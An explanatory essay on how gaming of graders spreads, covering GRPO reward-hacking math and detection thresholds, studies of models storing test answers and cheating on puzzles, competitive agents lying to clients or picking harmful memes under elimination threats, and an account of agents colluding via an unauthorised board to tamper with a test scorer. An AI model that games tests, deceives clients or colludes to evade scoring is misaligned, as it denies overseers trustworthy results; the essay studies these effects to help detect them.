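Whether standards loosen or tighten depends largely on which verdict benefits the evaluator. A garage inspecting a car gains if the car passes, while a contestant judging a rival gains if the rival fails. When the evaluator gains nothing either way, the other cases they see matter more, and doubtful work will probably look better as gaming spreads and worse as gaming becomes rare.

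A harsh evaluator isn't necessarily better at stopping gaming, because a contestant has just as much reason to reject a rival's honest work as gamed work, and more if the honest work is better. In the envelope tournament where ratings affected pay, students mainly undercounted the output of rivals who had produced more than they had, so a rival's lead of four envelopes shrank to about three. If the two coders reviewed each other's functions while competing for a bonus, the careful coder would reject the fast coder's stored answers, but the fast coder would also reject the careful coder's working code. These studies also compare different groups rather than tracking changes in anyone's standard, so the harshness might disappear as soon as the bonus did.

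### Do AI judges shift too?

Language models often grade other models' work, and they might also judge each piece against earlier ones. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor (2025) ask whether the effect Levari and colleagues found is universal or depends on context, and connect the question to AI. There is little direct evidence on whether a model grades its five-hundredth function by the same standard as its first.

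Whether the standard shifts depends largely on how the company sets up the grading. A model with fixed weights that grades each function in a new conversation can't react to a rise in gaming, because the other functions aren't in its context. If it grades 500 functions in one conversation, the earlier ones stay in its context and could affect its later judgments, as the earlier dots affected the students'. If the company asks it to rank functions against each other, the standard is relative, and a partly gamed function can rank first because the rest are worse.

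The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiment rejected almost every cheat, so it can hardly have become much more lenient about plain cheating. But that result doesn't cover doubtful cases, where the dot experiments give reason to look for a shift.

A company could test for such a shift by giving a model two matched sets of doubtful functions, one early in a long conversation and the other late. Between the two sets, the share of plainly gamed functions would rise gradually from 5% to 50% in some conversations and stay at 5% in others. If the model passed more of the late set only in conversations where gaming had become common, the rising share of gamed functions would be the likely cause. Adding conversations where the share rises suddenly would show whether the speed of the rise matters.

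Even a large shift would probably end with the conversation, unless the company retrained the model on its verdicts or gave them to the next reviewer as grading examples.

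## How does reinforcement learning spread gaming that it tolerates?

Reinforcement learning makes a model game its grader more often whenever gamed attempts get more reward on average than honest ones. The two kinds of attempt compete even if nobody designed the training as a contest, because a model that games more of its attempts makes fewer honest ones. Two separately trained models don't compete in this way, so one model's gaming affects the other only if something connects them, such as a prize they compete for, a market that replaces the losers, or a grader that changes in response to one of them.

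### Eight attempts at one task

Suppose the company replaces its coders with a model and trains it on their old jobs. It uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training models to write code. The model attempts each job several times, and a grader gives each attempt a reward r. The attempt's advantage is

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

On one job, the model makes eight attempts, and the grader gives 1 to any function that passes the example tests and 0 to any that fails. Two attempts store the test answers and pass. The other six are honest, and three of them pass. The group mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each passing attempt has an advantage of +0.77 and each failing one has −1.29. The honest attempts therefore average −0.26, while both gamed ones get +0.77. Without the gamed attempts, the honest ones would have averaged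 zero, because the advantages in any complete group average zero.

Gaming raises the group mean, but that isn't really what hurts honest work. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) points out that subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the average direction of training. The model's probabilities have to add up to 1, so it can't make all its attempts less likely at once. The model still learns to prefer working code to broken code. An honest attempt that passes has an advantage 2.07 higher than one that fails, compared with 2.00 if nobody had gamed.

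Honest work loses ground because gaming, as a habit, earns more. If g is the share of attempts that the model games, the average push towards gaming is proportional to

g(1 − g) × (average reward for gaming − average reward for honest work).

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives an expression of this form for good and bad answers and compares GRPO to natural selection. The push has the same direction under plain absolute reward, without a group mean. Dividing by the standard deviation mainly changes the speed, and it gives rare successes a large boost. A gamed attempt that passes has an advantage of +2.65 if the other seven attempts fail, compared with +0.77 if four of them pass.

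### How much detection is enough?

Let d be the detection probability. If undetected gaming earns 1 and detected gaming earns −k, a gamed attempt earns 1 − d(1 + k) on average. If honest attempts earn h on average, gaming grows when

d < (1 − h) / (1 + k).

The table gives this threshold for easy, middling and hard jobs.

| Honest attempts that pass | Detected gaming earns 0 (k = 0) | Detected gaming earns −1 (k = 1) |
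|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 90% | 45% |

If the company catches 70% of gaming and only withholds the reward, gaming earns 0.3 on average. Gaming doesn't spread on a job where half the honest attempts pass, because honest work earns 0.5 there. It does spread on a job where a tenth of them pass, because it earns three times as much as honest work. The threshold in the coders' contest depended on the prize and the fine, while the threshold here also depends on how hard the honest work is.

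Rad and colleagues find a similar tipping point for graders that make random mistakes. Learning goes in the right direction if the grader is more likely to accept a good answer than a bad one, and reverses if the opposite is true. This is the threshold above with k = 0, if honest attempts count as good and gamed ones as bad. When they trained a small model to write Python with artificial grading errors, its accuracy rose on one side of the tipping point and fell on the other. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of grading errors in this kind of training, also finds that the strength of the learning signal depends on the difference between those two acceptance rates.

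False alarms also help gaming, because they reduce the reward for honest work. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained the model Qwen3-4B in a coding environment where it could overwrite the tests. They simulated a monitor with 90% accuracy and random errors. When gaming first began to rise sharply, honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time, so the expected reward, after allowing for false alarms, was 0.8 for gaming and about 1.25 for honest work. Two real monitors with similar or higher measured accuracy did no better than the simulated ones, and in some comparisons did worse. A monitor's average accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to d, which depends on how often the monitor catches the particular tricks the model ends up using.

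The size of the penalty also matters, at least when detection is reliable. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trained models on a number puzzle in which they could either find the answer or tamper with the files that defined and checked it. For one model that had already learned to cheat, the researchers deducted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward of 1 whenever it cheated. All three penalties kept cheating below 20%, and larger ones worked better. With the smallest penalty, a cheat still earned 0.75, so by the formula the penalty should have worked only if honest attempts succeeded more than three-quarters of the time. They may have, since the same model reached about 78% when the researchers removed the cheating examples from its earlier training.

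The threshold also moves as the model learns. Suppose the company catches 70% of gaming, with no penalty beyond the lost reward, on jobs where 20% of honest attempts pass. Gaming earns an average of 0.3 and honest work earns 0.2, so gaming begins to spread. If the model's honest success rate reached 40%, gaming would earn less than honest work and start to decline. But the model improves its honest work only by attempting it, so if gaming spreads quickly enough, the honest success rate may never get that high.

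### Hard tasks, and some very easy ones

Wong and colleagues tested the effect of problem difficulty by mixing easier problems into the training data while keeping its size the same. Without a monitor, all ten runs ended in gaming on the hard set, where the model initially solved 20% of problems. Six in ten runs ended in gaming on the easy set, where it initially solved 49%. Gaming also took hold about 70 steps later on average on the easy set. Doubling the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps made little difference.

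The threshold alone can't explain this. With no detection, gaming earns more than honest work at any success rate below 100%, so it should eventually become the main strategy in the easy runs too. But its advantage is smaller on easy problems, which gives the model more time to learn to solve them honestly. Perhaps in some runs the model came to work honestly so consistently that it hardly ever tried gaming again.

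Difficulty also seems to encourage gaming before any training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played Wordle and two sliding or stacking puzzles that contained deliberate loopholes. Most models exploited the loopholes more often as the games got harder. Training on hard tasks may therefore start with more gaming and also reward it more strongly.

Training a model on easy problems before hard ones can make gaming spread sooner. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 GRPO runs on programming problems and recorded when at least half of a model's attempts were gamed. Models that started with easy problems reached that point earlier than models trained in many other orders, possibly because the hard problems then came all together, when there were few correct solutions to compete with the gaming.

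Deng and colleagues also built a simulator that learns from a few small runs how a reward for one kind of attempt changes the others. It predicted the typical takeover time to within about 11%, while an estimate from five real runs of the same training setup came within about 24%. They then used the simulator to choose four orderings of the same problems, which delayed takeover by 97% on average compared with four standard orderings.

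Models can also learn to game a reward sooner when tasks are very easy. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments in which a small Llama model wrote short texts to a list of requirements and earned a hidden extra reward for using the word "silver". The model used the word in half its texts after 38 steps when the requirements were almost impossible to meet, after 47 when they were trivially easy, and after 77 when there were seven requirements that it could gradually learn to meet.

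The coders' model can't gain anything by gaming a job it always gets right. But in Prime Intellect's experiment, a text could meet every requirement and still earn more by including the secret word. Once all the texts met the requirements, only the word made their rewards differ. GRPO makes this kind of bonus especially powerful because it divides by the standard deviation. If eight attempts differ only because some earn an extra 0.01, their advantages are as large as if those attempts had earned an extra 1.

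### Starting from almost nothing

Training can amplify a trick that the model tries very rarely, but it can't reward one that the model never tries. Prime Intellect had the same small model write stories about an ancient forest and rewarded a different word in each run.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories using it before training | Steps until half the stories used it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 84% | 0 |
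| Forgotten | 7.8% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.6% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% when the run ended at step 100. A behavior that occurs in about 0.16% of attempts would probably appear in only 2.5% of groups of 16 attempts, but in nearly 10% of groups of 64. This may be why Deng and colleagues found that more attempts per problem could make gaming start sooner.

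Some tricks are also harder to find than others. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), a model trained on mathematics problems could earn full reward by using a hint that gave away the answer. Making the hint harder to decode slowed the model down, but every version eventually reached nearly full reward.

A model can pick up a way to cheat from earlier training, and reinforcement learning can then make the cheating common. Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models on the number puzzle by reinforcement learning alone, and only two learned to cheat. They then took models that hadn't cheated and trained them on 15,599 worked examples from a stronger model before starting reinforcement learning. The stronger model had cheated in about 1.2% of the examples, and these cheating examples stayed in the training data because the filter kept everything that passed the tests. After training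 on the examples, the models still cheated in almost none of their attempts, but reinforcement learning then raised one model's cheating rate to over 96%.

Cheating generally spread faster when more of the examples contained it. Three small models began to cheat later when 5% of the 2,000 examples contained cheating than when 10% or 20% did. For one model, the proportion affected only the speed, and it ended up cheating about 80% of the time in every version. The other two also levelled off at a lower rate of cheating in the 5% version.

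A model's starting rate of gaming still doesn't reliably predict what it will do. Deng and colleagues found that a model that gamed more before training could take much longer to reach the halfway point than one that gamed less. They were comparing different starting models, whereas Prime Intellect changed only the rewarded word. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.1 8B barely cheated, even after seeing the examples. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, the researchers also found it harder than they expected to get models to game through reinforcement learning. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they were training tend not to carry a trick over from one coding problem to another.

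### Mistakes that earn reward without spreading

A grader can reward bad work throughout training without making it more common. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small coding models on a widely used set of problems with about three tests each. Some wrong programs pass these tests, and a much larger set of tests identified them. For the main model, wrong programs made up 14.5% of the rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change that could easily be chance. The share was also flat in a second model and fell slightly in a third. Training the main model with the larger set of tests instead of the original one improved its later performance by only 0.2 percentage points.

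About half of the main model's false passes were wrong programs, and most of the rest came from faults in the larger test set. The wrong programs looked like honest attempts with mistakes. On the problem that produced the most persistent false passes, all 55 wrong programs were different. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. Training sometimes favoured wrong programs. In about 12% of the main model's groups with any passing attempt, every pass was false, so wrong programs got all the positive advantages. That percentage did not clearly grow during training. In groups with both false and genuine passes, both earned the same reward, so the advantages didn't favour either.

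Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, offer a theory that can explain both Zhang's result and the runs where gaming took over. In their theory, two forces determine whether wrong answers make up a growing share of the answers a fixed grader accepts. The first favours wrong answers or has no effect, and it gets stronger as wrong answers become more common. The second can work in either direction, depending on whether learning to prefer correct answers to rejected ones also favours accepted wrong answers over correct ones.

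Both forces disappear if the changes that make wrong answers more likely also make correct answers more likely. This is roughly what happens when a model makes honest mistakes, because it is trying to solve the problem either way. Storing the test answers is a separate habit that can work on many tasks. Deng and colleagues saw this habit spread in runs where the model could read the example tests. At first, ordinary wrong programs that passed those tests were common and clear cases of stored answers were much rarer, but stored answers eventually dominated. One program with stored answers, for a problem about colouring a grid, returned the right answer for three particular grid sizes and zero for every other size.

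The company can't tell from its training scores whether the accepted answers are right. Moya and colleagues prove that the complete training record, including every prompt, answer and score, would look the same either way. In their language-model experiment, reward rose while correctness fell. To find out, someone has to check at least some of the accepted answers by other means.

### One model or two

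Suppose the company trains two models separately on absolute reward, and only the first discovers how to store the test answers. The first model's scores rise, but they enter only its own group means, so the second model's advantages are the same as if it had been trained alone.

Combining the two models' scores into one group mean wouldn't be enough to spread the gaming. The second model's honest attempts might then average −0.26 instead of zero, but subtracting the same amount from every attempt's score doesn't change which behavior training favors.

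Even a direct contest between models may not make gaming spread. If each model earns 1 for outscoring the other, half for a tie and nothing for a loss, a rival's gaming reduces the honest model's reward but doesn't change its incentive to game, as in the simplest tournament between the two coders. Relative reward spreads gaming only if the contest has a further feature, such as eliminating the lowest scorers.

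Models that share work or rewards are more closely connected. In *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (2026), different models train on each other's attempts, so a gamed attempt by one could directly teach another. Models that work as a team can also share credit. *Dr. MAS* (2026) describes how GRPO can give the advantage from a team's final result to every agent that contributed. If a coding agent games the tests and a reviewing agent approves the result, training would reinforce the approval along with the gaming. (Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, avoid this by comparing each verdict only with the same agent's verdict at the same point in other attempts.)

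Agents can also pick up tricks from each other's work without further training, as they did in Vaid's experiments. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that small models which had learned gaming through reinforcement learning passed it to stronger models through code and shared memory.

The threshold can shift if gaming changes the tasks or the grader. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) examines self-play, in which a model sets the problems it then learns to solve. Faulty problems got into the training data and led the model to set more of them. Performance collapsed at error rates where learning should continue according to Rad and colleagues' theory, which assumes a fixed set of problems.

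### A market that selects for wrong answers

Selection can lower a group's standards even if no member learns anything. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 agents a multiplication and subtraction problem with five-digit numbers in each of 25 rounds. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions each one followed.

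Every agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. Another had no fines but charged 1 unit for every output token (a word or part of one). When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a rewritten version of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents never received the payment rule or feedback on whether their answers were right, and they had no memory of earlier rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts didn't receive the rule either.

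For comparison, a third version had no payments and replaced two agents at random each round. The researchers ran each version ten times, with these average results:

| | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
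| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The two markets were about equally harsh at the start, when the average agent lost a little over 200 units a round in each. The second market didn't penalise accuracy directly, but it charged for tokens. Agents that wrote out their working were usually more accurate and used more tokens, so the charge drove careful agents out of business. The surviving prompts contained instructions such as "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder.

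The rise under random replacement may be due to chance, or the rewriting may have tended to produce prompts that encouraged fuller working. If it did, the charge for tokens outweighed that tendency. The experiment used one model and one kind of problem, and the researchers had adjusted some settings during a pilot. They didn't try a market that both fined wrong answers and charged for tokens, which would be closer to how a real company buys work.

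The second market rewarded the agents for worthless answers, which had much the same effect as tolerated gaming, even though the agents weren't trying to cheat anyone. Trend scoring would have found no drift in any single agent, because each agent kept the same prompt for as long as it survived. To see the decline, the company would have had to compare the whole group's work over time, including that of agents it had since replaced.

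## Do AI agents drop their norms when they compete?

AI agents in competitive experiments often lie, boast or choose harmful content more than agents doing a calmer version of the same task. It is harder to show that competition is the cause, because the experiments also reward agents for pleasing an audience that can't check the facts, or threaten them with elimination. Either could change an agent's behavior without a rival. In the one experiment with a control that can separate the effect of a threat from the effect of a rival, the threat increased harmful choices when the agent was alone.

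### Pleasing an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two drafts. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different life stories, who each chose their favourite draft. Training then made the model more likely to write the kind of draft that won. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou always instructed the models to stay faithful to their source material.

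The trained models then competed against their untrained versions on new material. The table gives the main results. The gain is how far the trained model's share of the audience's choices rose above 50%. GPT-4o judged which texts broke a norm.

| Task | Gain | Norm broken | Relative rise | Rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | Deceptive marketing | 14.0% | 2.28% to 2.60% |
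| Elections | 4.9% | Disinformation | 22.3% | 5.70% to 6.97% |
| Elections | 4.9% | Populist rhetoric | 12.5% | 26.69% to 30.01% |
| Social media | 7.5% | Disinformation | 188.6% | 1.66% to 4.79% |
| Social media | 7.5% | Encouraging harmful behavior | 16.3% | 1.60% to 1.86% |

The sales result is weaker than it sounds. A 14% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more pitches in a test set of 1,024. El and Zou ran the check three times, and in two of them Llama's rate was 2.54% both before and after training. The headline figures also come from different training runs. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised deception by only 5.7%, and the election figures pair Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation and populism.

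The social media result is firmer, at least for Qwen, whose rate of disinformation rose from under 2% to almost 5% in all three checks. But Llama's rate fell from 7.8% to 5.5% on the same task, even though its posts also became more popular. Results also varied with the audience. Misconduct rose in 18 of 20 comparisons with the first audience, but in only 13 of 20 when El and Zou repeated the training with simulated people described by age, income and similar details instead of a life story.

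This design involves very little competition. Each draft competes with another by the same model, and the model loses nothing when one draft beats the other. The audience chooses between the drafts without seeing the source material, so a pitch can win by inventing an attractive detail. One trained pitch described a watch case as silicone, which the product description never mentioned. The same invention would probably have scored well if the simulated shoppers had scored one draft at a time. El and Zou didn't test scoring drafts singly. They suggest that real users who can check facts might penalise fabrication.

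The result therefore looks like ordinary tolerated gaming. The gain in popularity is probably real, since people preferred the trained Llama model's pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. Deception can't explain most of that gain, because so few of the pitches were deceptive.

### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

The agents in *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) had real opponents. Two bidders competed for a contract from a client, played by GPT-4o, who saw only their public statements. In one of the 50 scenarios, the client wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. Neither bidder can truthfully promise both, because one charges $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs only 10 days but charges $6,500.

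After a session of five rounds, a bidder considered why it had won or lost and rewrote its own instructions. Ying and colleagues tested six models this way, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max. When the instructions didn't mention deception, the average results were:

| | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with at least one lie | 88% | 94% |
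| Turns containing a lie | 48% | 63% |

The bidders were already lying in most sessions before they had learned anything from competing, so the rewriting could not make lying much more common. Oddly, the "before" column also matches the results for bidding with a single message, where the last two rows should be identical by definition because each session has only one turn. The rise in the share of turns containing a lie therefore deserves some caution.

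Ying and colleagues also tried guiding the rewriting, using three models and ten scenarios in which the instructions permitted deception. They told some bidders not to lie, saying that getting caught would ruin their reputation. These bidders could still win, and Gemini won every contract. They lied in fewer turns (about 40%), but Gemini and Kimi K2 made more false claims in total, over five per session compared with about 3.7 after unguided rewriting. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher number as the extra rhetoric that honesty requires, although they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims.

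Deceptive strategies transferred to new contracts better than honest ones. When bidders used instructions developed in one scenario on nine others, Gemini and Qwen won every contract with deception-guided instructions, while Qwen won 67% with honesty-guided ones. Bidders whose instructions had not been rewritten won between 11% and 22%. A deceptive bidder can easily reuse the habit of promising whatever the client wants, but an honest bidder has to find a real strength that suits each client.

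These results don't show that having a rival caused the lying, because every bidder had one. A lone bidder would also have had a reason to lie, since the client couldn't check anything and was told to consider whether a bidder had explicitly promised to meet the requirements. The closest test was a version in which the bidders could question each other over several rounds. This closer contact didn't make lying more common. The first bidder lied in 80% to 92% of those sessions, depending on the pair of models, compared with 84% to 94% when each bidder sent a single message.

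### Debaters under threat of removal

Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Hunger Game Debate*, compared a contest with an ordinary discussion. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 debated in a group of four. In the competitive version, the prompt told them that the debate was a zero-sum game with one winner, and that the loser would receive nothing and be removed from the platform. Another model then rated their answers for boasting, inflammatory language, personal attacks and flattery. Ma and colleagues combined these ratings into a score for "over-competition":

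| Task | Ordinary debate | Competitive debate | Competitive debate with a fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding facts | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Open research questions | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

The increase was much larger on tasks with no right answer. It came mainly from boasting and inflammatory language, which may be more bad manners than a broken norm. The drop in the persuasive essays' factual accuracy, from 0.50 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, is more worrying.

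A fair judge, who commented on the quality of each answer after every round, reduced the over-competition score on all three tasks. The judge also raised the factual accuracy of the essays to 0.36, but the share of correct answers on the fact-finding task fell from 20% to 10%. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge made the debaters converge too early and discouraged the guessing needed in a difficult search.

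The presence of other agents wasn't enough to cause the effect, because the ordinary debate had them too. The competitive prompt introduced the contest and the threat of removal together, so the experiment can't show which one mattered. More rivals didn't increase the effect. With ten debaters the scores were 0.11, 0.89 and 0.92, all lower than with four, though the larger group also included different models. The debaters may also have been role-playing, since a prompt that describes a fight for survival suggests how a contestant should sound.

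### A threat without a rival

In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), each agent worked alone, so the effect of a threat can be seen without competition. In every round, the agent read about a real event, chose a meme about it and posted the meme to an online community to earn points called karma. Some memes were harmful, for instance because they used slurs or presented invented claims about a public figure as fact. The prompt included a warning that edgy or offensive memes had a 30% chance of removal, which would reduce the agent's karma.

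In the normal version, the agent had to increase its karma from 15,000 to 25,000. In the survival version, the target was 50,000, the prompt described a losing streak, and the agent would be eliminated if its karma fell to 10,000. Across ten models, the average rate of harmful picks rose from 42.9% in the normal version to 57.8% in the survival version, an increase of 14.8 percentage points (95% interval 10.4 to 19.3). The rate rose for every model, with increases ranging from 6.9 points for Mistral Small to 26.3 points for Qwen3-235B.

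"Harmful" is a broad label here. Sakib and colleagues reviewed 380 of these picks by hand and judged 152 to be genuinely harmful and 228 merely edgy.

The survival version changed several things at once, so Sakib and colleagues also tested them separately. They gave GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-32B the same 33 events in the same order, and varied only the prompt:

| Change to the prompt | Change in harmful picks (points) | 95% interval |
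|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent to pursue karma aggressively | −2.0 | −12.2 to 8.2 |
| Add threatening language but no elimination rule | −3.0 | −10.1 to 3.0 |
| Raise the target from 25,000 to 50,000 | −1.0 | −10.2 to 8.2 |
| Add an elimination rule in calm language | +9.2 | 1.0 to 17.3 |
| Add aggressive wording to that rule | +2.0 | −7.1 to 11.1 |

Only the elimination rule had a clear effect, raising harmful picks from 29.6% to 38.8%. The intervals are wide, so some of the other changes might matter a little, and the rule's effect was about 20 points in an earlier, less carefully matched test. Still, the other three experiments lack this control, which shows that a threat of elimination can weaken an agent's norms even when it has no competitors. The threat is therefore a plausible explanation for much of what happened in the debates.

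Another of the tests is evidence against explaining this as an instinct for self-preservation. Sakib and colleagues kept the pressure but asked the models to advise a client instead of investing for themselves, and harmful picks rose by a further 9.1 points on average. The models mentioned harm or risk more often when advising, so having their own survival at stake may have affected what they reported more than what they chose.

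The harmful picks were also a bad bet. A successful post in the right community earned six times a meme's base value, while a removed one lost four times that value. With a 30% chance of removal, a harmful meme therefore earned an average of

0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 4 = 3

times its base value, compared with 6 for a funny, harmless one. Harmful memes had slightly higher base values, but the best harmful choice was still worse than the best harmless one in all 98 events. In one example of the survival prompt, the agent is 3,240 karma away from elimination, while an average removal costs about 3,400. The threat pushed agents towards a choice that made elimination more likely. (They knew the chance of removal but not the size of the penalty.)

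### Ten agents in one market

Sakib and colleagues then put all ten models into the same market. Each agent could see a leaderboard, and agents that posted to the same community in the same round earned less. This table compares the share of harmful picks in the tournament with the shares when each model was alone:

| Model, in order of finish | Alone, normal | Alone, survival | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
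| Qwen3-235B | 31% | 58% | 22% |
| GPT-5.1 | 39% | 61% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 44% | 23% |
| Mistral Large | 38% | 55% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26% | 45% | 29% |
| Mistral Small | 31% | 38% | 29% |
| Qwen3-32B | 46% | 57% | 63% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38% | 45% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 79% | 90% | 88% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 72% | 85% | 92% |
| Average | 43% | 58% | 46% |

Among rivals, six models made more harmful picks than in the normal version and four made fewer. The average rose by about 3 points, much less than with the survival prompt. The comparison isn't a clean test of competition, because the tournament also changed the scoring and asked agents to think about their competitors' strategies. But seeing nine rivals clearly didn't have the uniform effect that the survival prompt had.

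The three agents with the fewest harmful picks took the top three places, and the two with the most took the last two. Those two were also among the weaker models, so they might have done badly anyway. To allow for this, Sakib and colleagues replaced each agent's harmful picks with its own average result from funny, harmless memes, and found that nine of the ten agents would have earned more.

This result is encouraging, but it follows largely from the rules of the market. Harmful memes were worth about half as much as harmless ones, so agents that chose them were bound to fall behind. For a typical event, a harmful meme could compete only if its chance of removal fell below about 9%. Whether honest agents win depends on how often the others are caught. In *Evolving Deception*, the client never caught a lie, and bidders gained by lying.

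Agents didn't become more careful after losing a post to removal. They made harmful picks 63.3% of the time in the next round, compared with 34.5% after a round without a removal. Part of this gap comes from pooling the agents, because the two Gemma models had the most removals and would have chosen harmful memes anyway. Based on each agent's overall rates, there would be a gap of about 5 points even if no agent reacted to removals. A fairer comparison would include only rounds that followed a harmful pick, because chance decided which of those posts the market removed.

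Better evidence comes from a separate test that raised the stated chance of removal from 30% to 50%. Harmful picks didn't fall in either the normal or the survival version. The agents weren't completely indifferent to the risk, though, since harmful picks in the survival version rose by 8 to 17 points when Sakib and colleagues lowered the chance to 20%.

### What if only the rival changed?

None of these four experiments varied whether the rival cheated. In the Lyon dice experiment, people lied less in a tournament when their opponent couldn't lie. An equivalent test for AI agents would put the same bidder against a rival that made only true claims, and then against one that lied and won. The client and the chance of winning would have to stay the same, so that the bidder had no other reason to change its behavior. Vaid's agents saw either honest or dishonest work by their teammates, but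 they didn't compete for prizes.

The design of *neuralFOMO* (2025), which looks for signs of envy in eight models, comes closer. Each model first divides points between itself and a peer with no mention of a competition. It chooses again after it is told whether it is ahead or behind, and once more after it is shown the peer's choice. Each new answer can then be compared with the same model's earlier ones. A version that tested rule-breaking would also need some agents to choose again without any news of a rival, since repeating the question may be enough to change a model's answer.

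### Sudden or gradual?

The change in *MemeEconomy* was immediate. Sakib and colleagues fitted a line to each model's choices to see whether harmful picks became more common over the rounds. Under the survival prompt, five models had a slight upward trend and five a slight downward one, and the average was almost exactly zero. The agents also named karma as their top priority from the start, before they had lost money or seen anyone else succeed with a harmful meme.

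The test has little power to detect a trend in any one model. Gemini 3 Flash's harmful picks rose by about 2 percentage points a round in the normal version, which would add up to 54 points over 25 rounds, but the rise wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.13). A steady rise shared by all ten models would have been much easier to detect.

A sudden change makes sense for models with fixed weights, because the threat was in the prompt from the first round. For a norm to weaken gradually, something has to build up, such as a record of other agents' work in the conversation or the effects of repeated training. (A group's average can also fall gradually as new agents replace old ones, as it did in the simulated market that charged for tokens.)

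The other experiments provide little evidence about gradual change. Ying and colleagues describe a drift towards deception, but they let their bidders rewrite their instructions only once, to avoid the complications of long-term drift. El and Zou's training changed the models step by step, but they compared the models only before and after training.

There is a hint of more gradual change in one version of the debates. When the debaters voted on whose answer was worst, their explanations became more aggressive over the rounds, and they more often disparaged an opponent to protect themselves. But the votes were also eliminating debaters, so the risk of elimination grew for those who remained.

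Norms that shift under one prompt may return under another. After the debates, Ma and colleagues told each of the four models that it had lost and asked what it thought of the others. All four praised their rivals more than 90% of the time. When told they had won, three still did so, while Gemini criticised the others in about 60% of cases. These answers suggest that most of the hostility was specific to the contest, though a questionnaire is weak evidence of how a model would behave in its next task.

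If so, trend scoring could miss the problem. A company that compared an agent's first week of work with its tenth would find no difference if the agent had lowered its standard on the first day. The company would need to give the agent the same tasks with and without the threat in its prompt.

### Cheating together

Agents that can compete don't always do so. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) studied agents that decided how much of a product to make, where total output affected the price. The agents tended to cooperate when the prompt described several rounds and the game wasn't zero-sum. This kind of cooperation can hurt customers, because producers who cooperate to limit output can charge more.

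In July 2026, a large group of AI agents cooperated to cheat. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a difficult cybersecurity test, intending each to work alone. According to an investigation by METR (2026) and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through an unauthorised message board. About 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it.

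The incident shows how quickly gaming can spread among agents. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the first agent set up the board after concluding that it couldn't solve its task legitimately. More than 50 others had posted within a few hours, and they soon had a method of cheating that worked across the whole test. They then wanted to know more about the scorer because they worried, mistakenly, that it would fail any agent that had obviously cheated.

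But the agents weren't competing. Each had its own task, and one agent's success didn't hurt another's chances. They shared their methods freely, and some deliberately ended their own runs to collect information about the scorer for the others. A contestant in a rank-order tournament would have had good reason to keep a working cheat secret. Gaming can therefore spread faster among cooperating agents than among rivals.

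How much the agents influenced each other's willingness to cheat is harder to tell, because they all faced the same very difficult test and some might have cheated without encouragement if they had known how. The rate of 700 out of 1,200 doesn't apply to agents in general, since it excludes the many thousands that never used the board. OpenAI has also said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, so the apparently sudden outbreak in July might have developed over two months.

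## How do AI reviewers come to approve work they have not checked?

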